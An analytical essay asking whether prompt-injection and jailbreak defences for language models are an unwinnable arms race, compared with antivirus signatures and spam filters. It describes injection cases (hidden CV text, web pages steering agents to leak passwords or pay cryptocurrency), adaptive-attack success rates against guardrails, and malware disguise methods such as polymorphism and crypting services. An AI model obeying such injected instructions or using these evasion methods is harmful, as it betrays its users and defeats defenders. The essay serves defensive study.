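# Are prompt-level defences an unwinnable arms race? Evidence from virus signatures, spam filters and CAPTCHAs

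## What prompt-level defences are and what winning would mean

Prompt-level defences are safeguards meant to stop people from manipulating a large language model through the text it reads. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Some safeguards inspect the text entering or leaving the model, and others change how the model responds to it. They matter more now that companies turn models into agents, which browse the web, read email, run programs and spend money for their users. Tricking an agent can therefore lead to harmful actions as well as wrong text.

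Many people who write about computer security think these defences are bound to lose. They argue that attackers will always find a new wording, that defenders will always be patching the last one, and that spam filters and antivirus software have already shown how such a race ends. Whether they are right depends on how the attacks work and on what "losing" means, a word they do not all use in the same sense.

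### One stream of text

Several parties contribute text to a single exchange with a model. A developer writes standing instructions, such as "you are a travel assistant; never book without asking". A user types a request. The software around the model then fetches outside material, such as web pages, emails and files. The software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) before the model processes it.

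Labels inside the sequence are supposed to keep its parts distinct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that each label marks a stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own earlier output, or material from an outside tool. The labels also determine priority, so the developer's text outranks the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions.

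Nothing in the machinery enforces that ranking. A label is simply more input, one influence among many on the next token. Ye and colleagues found that models infer where text comes from largely by how it sounds, so a sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request can acquire a user's authority. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre from December 2025, says that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". (Databases, by contrast, can keep commands and stored values strictly apart.)

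Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside material would not solve the problem, because users often want it to follow some of them. A user who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual wants it to follow the manual's instructions, while a user who asks for a summary of the same manual does not. The text is the same in both cases, so whether the agent should follow it depends on the user's purpose.

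### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case in which a user asks for help finding a flat, and text in one listing gets the model to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria.

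A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. Suppose a developer trains a model not to write pupils' homework. A pupil asks for a short story in which a teacher reads a perfect essay aloud, and the model writes the essay as part of the story.

People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained about the confusion in a post, "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His test for prompt injection, quoted in Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text together. Others use "prompt injection" for both attacks, so a claim that prompt injection is unsolvable may be about either or both.

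The difference matters in practice because prompt injections and jailbreaks involve different people. Anyone who can place text where an agent will find it can attempt a prompt injection, and the victim is the user, or the user's employer, who often sees nothing unusual. The model's developer can respond by retraining it, the company running the product can add a detector or restrict what the agent may do, and the user can give the agent narrower tasks and less access. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and has no reason to report it, and any victims are outside the conversation, so defence falls almost entirely to the developer. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, points out that a business running a chatbot on somebody else's model prevents little harm by guarding it, since the user can go to the original model instead.

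Criminal interest in prompt injection is fairly recent. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant extent. By July 2026 the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals building tools for such attacks. Neither report gives a figure for losses.

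### Two kinds of defence, two kinds of test

An instruction defence tells or trains the model which text to obey and which to treat only as data. The simplest version is a sentence in the developer's instructions or a set of marks around outside material. A version that takes more work trains the model on many examples until it favours trusted instructions over text that merely resembles them.

A classifier defence is a separate detector that either blocks suspicious inputs or outputs, or reads the model's internal states for signs of an attack. The industry calls many of these products guardrails. OpenAI says it uses such monitors in addition to training because it can update them quickly when a new attack appears.

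A model can resist an attack for a good reason or a fragile one, and the result looks the same from outside. Ye and colleagues describe a web page with hidden text telling an agent to send a file of passwords to a stranger. The model may refuse because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, which has no authority to instruct it, so rewording the attack would not help. Or it may refuse because its training included many requests for password files and it learned to refuse those, which leaves it exposed to unfamiliar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences depend mostly on the second kind of refusal. This is similar to how antivirus software uses a signature, which is a pattern taken from a known malicious program, to recognise copies of that program.

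Testing can reveal which it is, provided the attacks adapt to the defence. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly revises the attempt in response to how that defence behaves. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the non-adaptive attacker uses one default pop-up and landing page for each attack, while the adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and learn from its responses.

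The gap between the two can be enormous. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) in a simulated workplace. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and put a malicious instruction in the data it had to read. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user tasks and testing them on others. The best of these succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern in two instruction defences, where static attacks had success rates as low as 1% and adaptive attacks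 succeeded more than 95% of the time.

A low success rate under static attack is therefore very weak evidence that a defence is strong. An adaptive test may overstate the risk, since it may give the attacker more feedback than someone who plants text on a web page and never sees what the agent did. But such an attacker can often practise on a copy of the same product, and the attacks that CAISI reused in new settings suggest that this practice transfers.

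### The claim that defenders must lose

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has made the claim several times, with varying strength. In August 2025, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) stated that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Two months later, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier, 2025), an essay written with Barath Raghavan, argued that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". If developers put marks around untrusted text, attackers will include the marks. If developers rank instructions, attackers will claim the higher rank. If they add a second model as a guard, attackers can target both models. Signatures and anomaly detectors assume that hostile input looks different from normal input, but a prompt injection consists of ordinary language, which the system is built to act on.

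Schneier goes further in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, arguing that vendors can block particular techniques once somebody discovers them, but that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". Later in the essay, Schneier is less certain about whether anyone could build a model that takes commands and untrusted text through one channel and is still immune, writing, "We honestly don't know". *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 article by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, tells defenders to assume that the first step of an attack will succeed and to concentrate on stopping the later ones. By the end of July, after looking at test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Schneier (2026) held in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that defenders are getting much better at it in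 specific cases.

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public competition that collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts, and now sells courses and red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Schulhoff says commercial guardrails do not work. Their makers test them on fixed sets of prompts written to fool other models, so the scores overstate how well they work. In live contests, guardrails slowed attackers down a little but did not deter them. Schulhoff says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", meaning that a programmer who fixes a fault in ordinary software can be nearly certain that it is gone, while someone who fixes a fault in a language model cannot.

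The number of possible prompts does not determine how long an attacker needs to find one that works, which weakens one of Schulhoff's arguments. Schulhoff puts the number of possible prompts to a model such as GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeros, and is right that a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks would still leave more than anyone could test. But the search time matters more to an attacker. Two of Schulhoff's other points make the outlook less bleak. Schulhoff thinks most companies have little to fear, because a chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do hardly any damage. Schulhoff also argues that forbidding a topic outright is easier than defending an agent, since a model can learn never to discuss bombs more readily than it can learn when to send an email. If so, defences may work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections.

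*I Built a Prompt Injection Guard in 48 Hours* makes the most explicit comparison with older contests. Felker, a software developer, spent a company hackathon building a detector for injected instructions. The first version matched text patterns, and changing one word got an attack past it. The second was a small language model that Felker trained further on examples of data theft. It scored about 0.97 out of 1 on Felker's own tests, but it then missed a plain request in Spanish that asked the agent to read a file of secrets and post it to a website. Felker concluded that this was "a structurally unwinnable classification game", of the kind that spam filters and signature-based antivirus software "have been losing for decades".

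A two-day prototype that fails on Spanish has a gap in its training data, which a bigger project could fill. Felker argues that filling such gaps never ends, because a list of dangerous computer commands is finite, whereas "Meaning has no boundary". That may well be right, but Felker gives no evidence for the historical claim, and relying on it is odd in an essay about the danger of analogies. Felker had expected to succeed because the problem resembled one that a different tool had solved. Expecting failure because the problem resembles spam is the same kind of inference.

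*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues for the claim without an analogy. Its premise is that whether information should be passed on depends on the context: who sends it, to whom, and under what norms. An attacker who controls some of what the agent reads can supply a false context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the rules enough to stop this will also block some legitimate transfers. If this is right, some errors of one kind or the other will always remain, but the argument does not establish how many, or how much effort each successful attack takes.

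### Elimination, containment, abandonment

Such a contest can end in three quite different ways, and the word "unwinnable" blurs them.

Elimination means that the class of attack no longer works. The best evidence would be a property of the design that holds however clever the attacker is. The next best would be years of failed attempts by skilled, adaptive attackers. A perfect test score is much weaker evidence. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, and attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios.

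Under containment, attacks continue, but losses stay low enough for the system to remain useful. Laboratory success rates alone cannot show this. It would take records from real use, showing how much money and data were lost, how many harmless messages were blocked, what attackers spent, and whether people kept using the system. OpenAI has containment in mind when it compares prompt injection to online scams and expects to manage the problem for a long time. David C sets the same aim, saying that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

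Abandonment means that defenders give up the method because it no longer separates attackers from legitimate users. The first sign would be a high error rate, with defenders unable to stop attackers without also turning away a large share of legitimate users. Companies would then withdraw or replace the products that rely on the method.

Nearly all the arguments above are against the possibility of eliminating attacks. Containment could still succeed if they were all sound. Even if some attack will always work, whether the defence is worthless depends on how rare attacks are, how often an attacker can try, and how much a successful attack harms the victim.

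### What the percentages mean in use

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of which are attacks. Its classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. That gives 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. To make false alarms as rare as true ones, the defender would have to cut the false-positive rate about tenfold without missing more attacks. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were attacks, about ten in eleven of the same classifier's alarms would be real.

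Scores like Felker's don't show this. The 0.97 was an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. The second share depends on how common attacks are in the test. The imaginary classifier above would have an F1 of more than 0.99 on a test set that is half attacks, but only about 0.17 on the million exchanges. Whether its false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. A thousand unnecessary requests for confirmation would bother hardly anyone, while a thousand frozen accounts might make the product fail.

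Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an attack that works 1% of the time, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, and the attacker then needs 1,000 tries to get back to 63%. An imperfect defence can therefore still multiply the attacker's work, and if the defender notices failed attempts and cuts the attacker off, k stays small.

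Published results show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Schneier's July 2026 post. The attack sets may differ, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
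| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% | Schneier |

The formula overestimates success every time, most likely because the average combines easy and hard cases. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other ninety-nine, the success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after a hundred. CAISI saw something similar when it repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, but the formula would have predicted almost 100%. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who can choose a target will pick the scenario where attacks always succeed.

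## Virus signatures and what replaced them, 1984 to 2026

The contest between virus writers and antivirus software is the oldest that Felker and others cite against prompt-level defences. Antivirus software began by searching files for pieces of known viruses, and evading that search eventually became so cheap that criminals now buy evasion as a routine service. Most computers still stayed usable. Defenders added methods that depend less on a file's contents and more on where it came from, how many people already have it and what it does when it runs.

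### How a scanner finds a virus

A computer virus, in the original sense, is a program that copies itself into other programs. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains how the first scanners detected them. An analyst at an antivirus company took apart a sample of the virus and picked out a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that was unique to the virus and present in every infection. The company added the signature to its product, and customers' scanners searched each program for it. If no signature matched, the scanner reported the program as uninfected, even if it contained a virus that no analyst had seen.

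Searching whole files was slow on the computers of the 1980s, so programmers took shortcuts. Nearly all viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners started at the first instruction that a program runs and followed its jumps from there. Both shortcuts relied on virus writers' habits, which some writers later changed by hiding their code in the middle of a program.

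The method's weakness is delay, because a signature requires a sample, which often comes from a computer that has already been attacked. The delay matters much more when criminals email a malicious file to thousands of people in one morning than it did when viruses travelled from diskette to diskette. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, warned that antivirus software would very probably fail to recognise such an attachment during the first 12 to 24 hours.

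### Cohen's proof

Perfect detection was out of reach from the start. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and always say correctly whether it is a virus. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, it always answers, and the answer is always right.
2. Write a new program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
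3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing harmful. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
4. When D answers "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. When D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist.

Scanners can still do a lot within this limit. A real scanner can flag CV, which produces one false alarm about a program that nobody needs. It can also give up on files that take too long to analyse. Cohen noted that defenders can detect any particular virus and that attackers can evade any particular detector, and he proposed accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses. For example, a defender could raise an alarm when a program performs a normally rare action too often. An attacker who knew the threshold would stay below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly. The proof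 doesn't establish how many errors a good detector must make, and the same question applies to the similar proofs that researchers have since produced for language-model filters.

Detecting viruses by watching what programs do runs into the same difficulty. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, may produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. The abstract of Cohen's 1984 paper lists the kinds of system that could be protected at all, and the only one that seemed usable was a system that limits how programs and information pass from one user to another. App stores later did something close to this.

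### Disguises, 1988 to 2007

Virus writers first responded to signatures by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus such as Cascade scrambles its main body with a different key in each infection, so the body looks different each time. The virus still needs a short, unencrypted routine to unscramble the body. At first that routine never changed, so analysts took their signatures from it. But it often contained only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and short signatures are more likely to match harmless programs by accident. Scanners therefore also tried to decrypt the body and check it directly.

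In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, a polymorphic virus, meaning one that varied the unscrambling routine as well. Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history supplied by an antivirus company, records that the longest sequence shared by all copies of the early polymorphic viruses was two bytes, and that a later version cut it to one. Any given two bytes turn up by chance about once in 65,000 bytes of random data, so a two-byte signature would constantly flag harmless programs. Antivirus programmers instead had to write a set of logical tests for each virus. Companies that had been copying signatures from newsletters or competitors could not do this, and many products still missed these viruses two years later. The tests also caused more false alarms.

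A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger then made the technique available to others through the Mutation Engine, a ready-made component that produced polymorphic disguises. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported on it in 1992. Ször and Ferrie report in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that, in tests, most scanners missed some of the files infected by viruses that used the engine, occasionally as many as 10%. The missed copies kept spreading, so if the owner replaced only the files that the scanner had found, the undetected infections could eventually take over the whole machine, and the scanner would then report nothing.

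The defenders' best reply was to run the virus safely until it removed its own disguise. Nachenberg describes a scanner that runs a suspect program in a simulated computer, where it can do no damage. The virus has to unscramble itself to work, and the scanner then searches the simulated memory for a signature of the virus's main body, which is the same in every copy. With this scanner, an analyst could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while its writer might have spent weeks or months on the disguise.

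Emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would wait that long. To evade a scanner that gave up after a few instructions, a virus writer could put harmless instructions first. Some viruses could also use instructions that worked on older processors but not on the one being simulated. In 1997, Nachenberg judged the polymorphic battle "under control" but the wider war far from won. A few years later, Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses were now considered boring, though some products had not survived them.

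Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own instructions in each generation while keeping the same effect, so they have no constant body for an emulator to reveal. Win32/Ghost, one of the simplest, shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, but signatures could still find it because the subroutines themselves didn't change. A huge number of variants therefore doesn't guarantee success if they all have something in common, which is also a reason to be wary of Schulhoff's count of possible prompts.

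Zmist was much harder to detect. It took a program apart, inserted its own instructions among the program's and put everything back together. In its encrypted form, it made one section of the program reserve at least 32 kilobytes more memory without changing the section's size on disk. Scanners could check for this, but harmless compressed programs can look the same. Another method separated the code into instructions and checked whether the important ones came in the right order. Ször and Ferrie warned that shortcuts often produced too many false alarms, and that most products still missed one older metamorphic virus from time to time. Even so, the metamorphic viruses of the 1990s never became a serious problem for ordinary users.

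Packers caused more trouble in everyday use. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program, which unpacks itself when it runs. Defenders again let the program unpack itself. The research system *Eureka* tracks a running file until it appears to have unpacked, then copies it from memory for analysis. But defenders can't block every packed program, because honest companies use packers to shrink downloads and protect their code from copying. In the comments under Krebs on Security's 2014 article, Bartosz Wójcik, a developer of protection software, complained that he had lost many customers because antivirus products flagged the protected programs as viruses.

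### A test of scanners that only read

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) shows how far an attacker could get against static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The researchers built a tool that rewrites finished programs without their source code. They applied it to three computer worms and tested the rewritten worms on four commercial scanners, all of which had recognised the originals.

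The tool attacks the fixed numbers in a program, such as the address of the next instruction to run. It replaces them with calculations that always give the same number but are hard to work out by reading. The strongest version tests a formula built like this:

(a or b or c) and (d or e or f) and ...

Each letter stands for a true-or-false variable or its opposite. Moser and colleagues chose formulas that no combination of values can make true. The program fills in random values, and the formula is false every time, so the result is always 0. An analyser that only reads the code would have to determine that no combination makes the formula true, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every such formula.

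Kaspersky's and Ikarus's scanners missed all three rewritten worms. McAfee's and AntiVir's missed one each, so 8 of the 12 checks failed. The other four succeeded largely because of signatures taken from the worms' stored data, which the tool had not changed. Changing a few bytes of that data was enough to defeat those signatures. An academic detector designed to recognise what code does, however it is written, also missed all three worms. It looked for a program that finds its own file and copies it elsewhere.

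The disguise made programs larger, by 237% on average with the simpler calculations, and demanding ones ran about 50% slower. Neither matters much to criminals when the program runs on somebody else's computer. The rewriting was also fairly reliable, as only 11 of 774 Linux programs crashed afterwards. The argument doesn't depend on the small sample of three worms, because the hidden numbers are hard to recover by reading the code. Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders needed to watch programs run, because most of these disguises stop working then.

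### Testing against the scanner in private

The number of viruses had meanwhile grown beyond what analysts could handle one at a time. Computer Knowledge's history gives a figure of about 150 at the end of 1990, and Nachenberg gives more than 10,000 by November 1996. By 2012, Google's researchers had found over 41,000 different files with similar behaviour in a single criminal campaign. Antivirus companies automated much of their work and, according to Krebs, criminals responded with the crypting service.

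A crypting service keeps changing the disguise on a customer's malware and rescanning it with all the available antivirus products until none of them detects it. The service is sold by subscription, and some providers automate the whole process and put the finished file back on the customer's server. This method is called an adaptive attack when it is used against prompt-level defences. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that nearly all data-stealing malware is crypted at some point, and that most serious criminals pay a trusted specialist to do it.

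The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, found that prices for disguising a file start at US$25 for a single automated job, while complicated or rapid work costs thousands. Many sellers promise to disguise the file again once antivirus products start to detect it. As proof of quality, they supply a report from a "counter-antivirus" service, which scans files with legitimate antivirus products but, unlike the public service VirusTotal, shares nothing with defenders. By the time a defender finds a disguised file and circulates a signature, the criminal may already be using a new version.

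An attacker who owns a copy of the scanner can test viruses against it in private until one gets through, and release only that one. The defender never sees the failed attempts, so has no chance to respond to them by cutting the attacker off.

On 27 May 2025 the United States, working with Dutch and Finnish authorities, seized four domains that offered crypting and private scanning (The Hacker News, 2025). They included AvCheck and Cryptor.biz. Krebs had described Cryptor.biz two years earlier as a long-running service trusted by some of the biggest names in cybercrime. The Australian advisory from September 2026 still describes a working market with customer support. Language models can presumably produce disguises too, but a new disguise already cost only $25 a file, so making it cheaper may not change much.

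### What "dead" meant

In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus was "dead". He estimated that antivirus software caught 45% of cyberattacks, according to ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead*, and described a shift from keeping attackers out to detecting and responding to them once they were inside. The remark is still quoted as an admission of defeat, but Dye was also talking about money. Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*, quotes his next sentence: "We don't think of antivirus as a moneymaker in any way." He said this even though antivirus still brought in 40% of Symantec's revenue, according to PBS.

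The 45% figure is an executive's estimate, made while the company was promoting a new strategy, and it is unclear which attacks it counts. The general point was already familiar in the industry. ESET (2013), another antivirus company, had called signature detection "primarily a fallback technology" behind methods based on behaviour and reputation. Schneier replied to Dye in *Is Antivirus Dead?* (2014) that antivirus fails against malware designed to get past it but stops the many unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation".

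Customers seem to have agreed. More than a year later, *AV Can't Stop Zero-Day Attacks and They're Hurting Productivity* (Richardson, 2015) cited a survey in which 73% of large organisations had at least two antivirus products installed. Richardson, who worked for a company selling backup software, meant this as a criticism.

### Reputation

A crypting service can change every byte of a file, but the result is a new file with no history, and file reputation takes advantage of this. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Google built into its Chrome browser to judge Windows downloads without examining their contents.

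Chrome first checks the download's address against a list of known malicious sites, and then checks the site and the publisher against a list of trusted ones. These checks settle about 70% of downloads. For the rest, Chrome sends Google's server a description of the file: its address, size and digital fingerprint, the pages that led to it, and who signed it, if anyone did. The server looks up what fraction of the files Google has analysed from the same site or network were malicious, and a rule can treat the download as suspicious if that fraction exceeds a set threshold.

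Another rule covers files with no history. If Google has never analysed the file, no trusted publisher has signed it, and neither the file nor the site is popular, the server returns "unknown" and Chrome warns the user. Unlike a signature scanner, which stops only files that match a known signature, this rule triggers a warning unless there is some evidence in the file's favour. New, unsigned software from honest developers may trigger the same warning, but the user can choose to keep the file.

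Legitimate software comes from few enough sites and publishers to make this workable. Google's first list of trusted sites had 243 entries and covered about 47% of the relevant downloads. Rajab and colleagues estimated that 1,000 sites would cover 73%, and 1,000 trusted publishers about 85%.

About 200 million people used the system between February and July 2012. It identified around 5 million malware downloads a month that Google's existing list of bad sites had missed. In June it caught about 70% of malicious downloads, and for most of the period it wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones that reached the server. Its overall accuracy of 98.6% is not very informative, because most downloads are harmless and a system that never warned anybody would also score well.

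How much a false-positive rate matters depends on the setting. The server handled 8 to 10 million requests a day and issued 200,000 to 300,000 warnings. If 1% of harmless requests led to a warning, nearly 90,000 warnings a day were false, or roughly a third of all warnings. The true share may be lower, because Google's analysis sometimes misclassified malicious files as clean. But even 90,000 false warnings a day, spread over 200 million users, is only one per person about every six years.

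Rajab and colleagues also gave about 8,400 files that their system had flagged to four antivirus engines. The best engine flagged 25% of them, and all four together flagged less than 40%. Rajab and colleagues rule out false alarms as an explanation because their system's false-positive rate was low, but even a low rate across all downloads can make false alarms a large share of the flagged files, which were the only files in this sample. The engines also had no access to their makers' online services. The comparison therefore exaggerates the system's advantage over the engines, though the engines would probably have done poorly in a fairer test too.

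In February 2012, criminals were distributing a fake antivirus program that locked the victim's computer and demanded a fee. They changed the file roughly every ten minutes and, in about two weeks, used more than 13,000 web domains, half of which lasted under seven minutes. Only one of 40 antivirus engines recognised a sample. Yet the whole campaign ran from five network addresses. Rajab and colleagues suspect that the criminals saw no need to change these because few defenders blocked by address. Chrome warned users from the beginning because the files were unknown.

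Attackers also find it harder to test malware privately against a reputation system. A criminal can buy a scanner, but the record of what 200 million people have downloaded stays on Google's servers, and each query gives Google information about the file. Mail providers have a similar advantage when they judge senders by past behaviour. However, attackers can exploit somebody else's good reputation. According to *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026), the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives announced in June 2026 that it had found malware on Fab.com, a platform its users had good reason to trust.

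### Signed programs, app stores and behaviour

Code signing ties a program's reputation to a stable publisher identity. The publisher signs the program with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Changing the file breaks the signature, so a criminal can't disguise a program and keep an honest publisher's name on it. The criminal has to steal a key or obtain a certificate under a false identity, both of which are harder than crypting a file. In Google's data, most requests for malware involved unsigned files, so a trusted signature was good evidence that a program was safe, though some malware was signed.

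An app store takes this further by becoming the main way to get programs onto a device. Its operator identifies developers, reviews their programs before release and can withdraw a bad one from everybody at once. This resembles the limit on sharing that Cohen thought practical in 1984. But the operator also decides what people may run, and its reviewers can be fooled like any other detector. Open platforms can get part of the benefit from application control, which lets a computer run only approved programs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for workstations and servers. Rajab and colleagues thought lists of approved programs could work inside companies but could not keep up with all the software the public downloads.

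If a malicious program does get in, its behaviour may still reveal it. A program that steals passwords has to read them, however its code is disguised, and crypted malware has to decrypt itself in memory to run. The Australian advisory therefore tells organisations to focus on scanning memory and watching for unusual activity. Attackers have adapted to this too, and crypting services offer malware that waits before acting, stops if it detects a simulated computer, or hides inside a legitimate Windows process. These tricks exploit the same weaknesses as the do-nothing instructions of the 1990s, but a monitor on the victim's real computer has an advantage over an emulator, because malware achieves nothing if it stays inactive on the real computer.

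### How well the combination works in 2026

Panda's results in AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, reported in the MalwareTips forum thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026*, show how much the newer layers add. The software detected 56.1% of the malware samples without an internet connection and 88.2% with one. When testers ran the remaining samples, so that the software could also react to their behaviour, its protection rate rose to 99.17% of all samples.

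Panda also raised 54 false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) points out that a company can easily achieve a high detection score if it doesn't mind flagging harmless files. The laboratory's larger *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products, checked whether each threat altered the test computer, and lowered the awards of products with too many false alarms.

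These tests use malware already in circulation. Some of it will have been crypted, but nobody wrote it to defeat a specific customer's defences, so the scores are a better guide to how well the products protect ordinary users than to how well they protect a company that a skilled criminal has targeted.

For signatures alone, the outcome was close to abandonment. Defenders stopped relying on them as the main barrier once creating a new disguise took less work than recognising it, but they never switched them off. The Australian advisory still tells organisations to use signatures and update them at least daily, since they stop old malware and careless criminals with little effort. The wider system reached containment for most users. Attacks never ended, but people went on downloading programs, with few false alarms and a good chance of protection. The case for containment is weaker for organisations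 that criminals target individually, where one crypted file that gets through can lead to stolen data or ransomware. Felker's description of antivirus as a losing game is fair for the signature scanner, but the products still called antivirus no longer depend on it.

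## Spam filters that read the message, 1998 to 2026

Spam filters are Felker's other example of defenders who have been losing for decades. No attempt to end spam (unsolicited bulk email) has succeeded, but filters now keep nearly all of it out of people's inboxes, even though spammers know roughly how filters work and can rewrite a message as often as they like. The biggest change came when programmers stopped describing spam by hand and let filters learn from mail people had already sorted.

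### Rules written by hand

The first filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". According to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), this worked badly because honest people sometimes use the same words and spammers soon switched to "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". Some commercial products let users write more elaborate rules, but Sahami, Dumais and colleagues pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that few users could write good ones, and those who did would have to keep revising them as the junk changed. Rules also give a yes or no without a degree of confidence, so a user can't set the filter to block only messages that are almost certainly junk.

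In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending six months on such rules. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of Graham's spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate mail. But the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages, an error Graham considered about ten times worse than letting spam through.

### Scoring a message with naive Bayes

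Sahami and colleagues had already tried something better. A naive Bayes filter starts with two piles of old mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. For a new message containing the words w1, w2 and so on, it calculates the odds that the message is spam:

odds = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(w1 | spam) / P(w1 | legitimate) × P(w2 | spam) / P(w2 | legitimate) × ...

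P(w1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the first word. The first fraction, P(spam) / P(legitimate), gives the odds that a message is spam before the filter checks any words.

Suppose a filter receives the message "Claim your free prize tomorrow" and half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds that the message is spam are 1. The word frequencies below are invented. "Your" is equally common in spam and legitimate mail, so it doesn't change the odds.

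| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 8% | 2% | 4 |
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| tomorrow | 2% | 10% | 0.2 |

The odds are 1 × 4 × 6 × 20 × 0.2 = 96 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. Graham's filter blocked anything above 90%, so it would block this message. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9% to protect legitimate mail, so their filter would deliver it.

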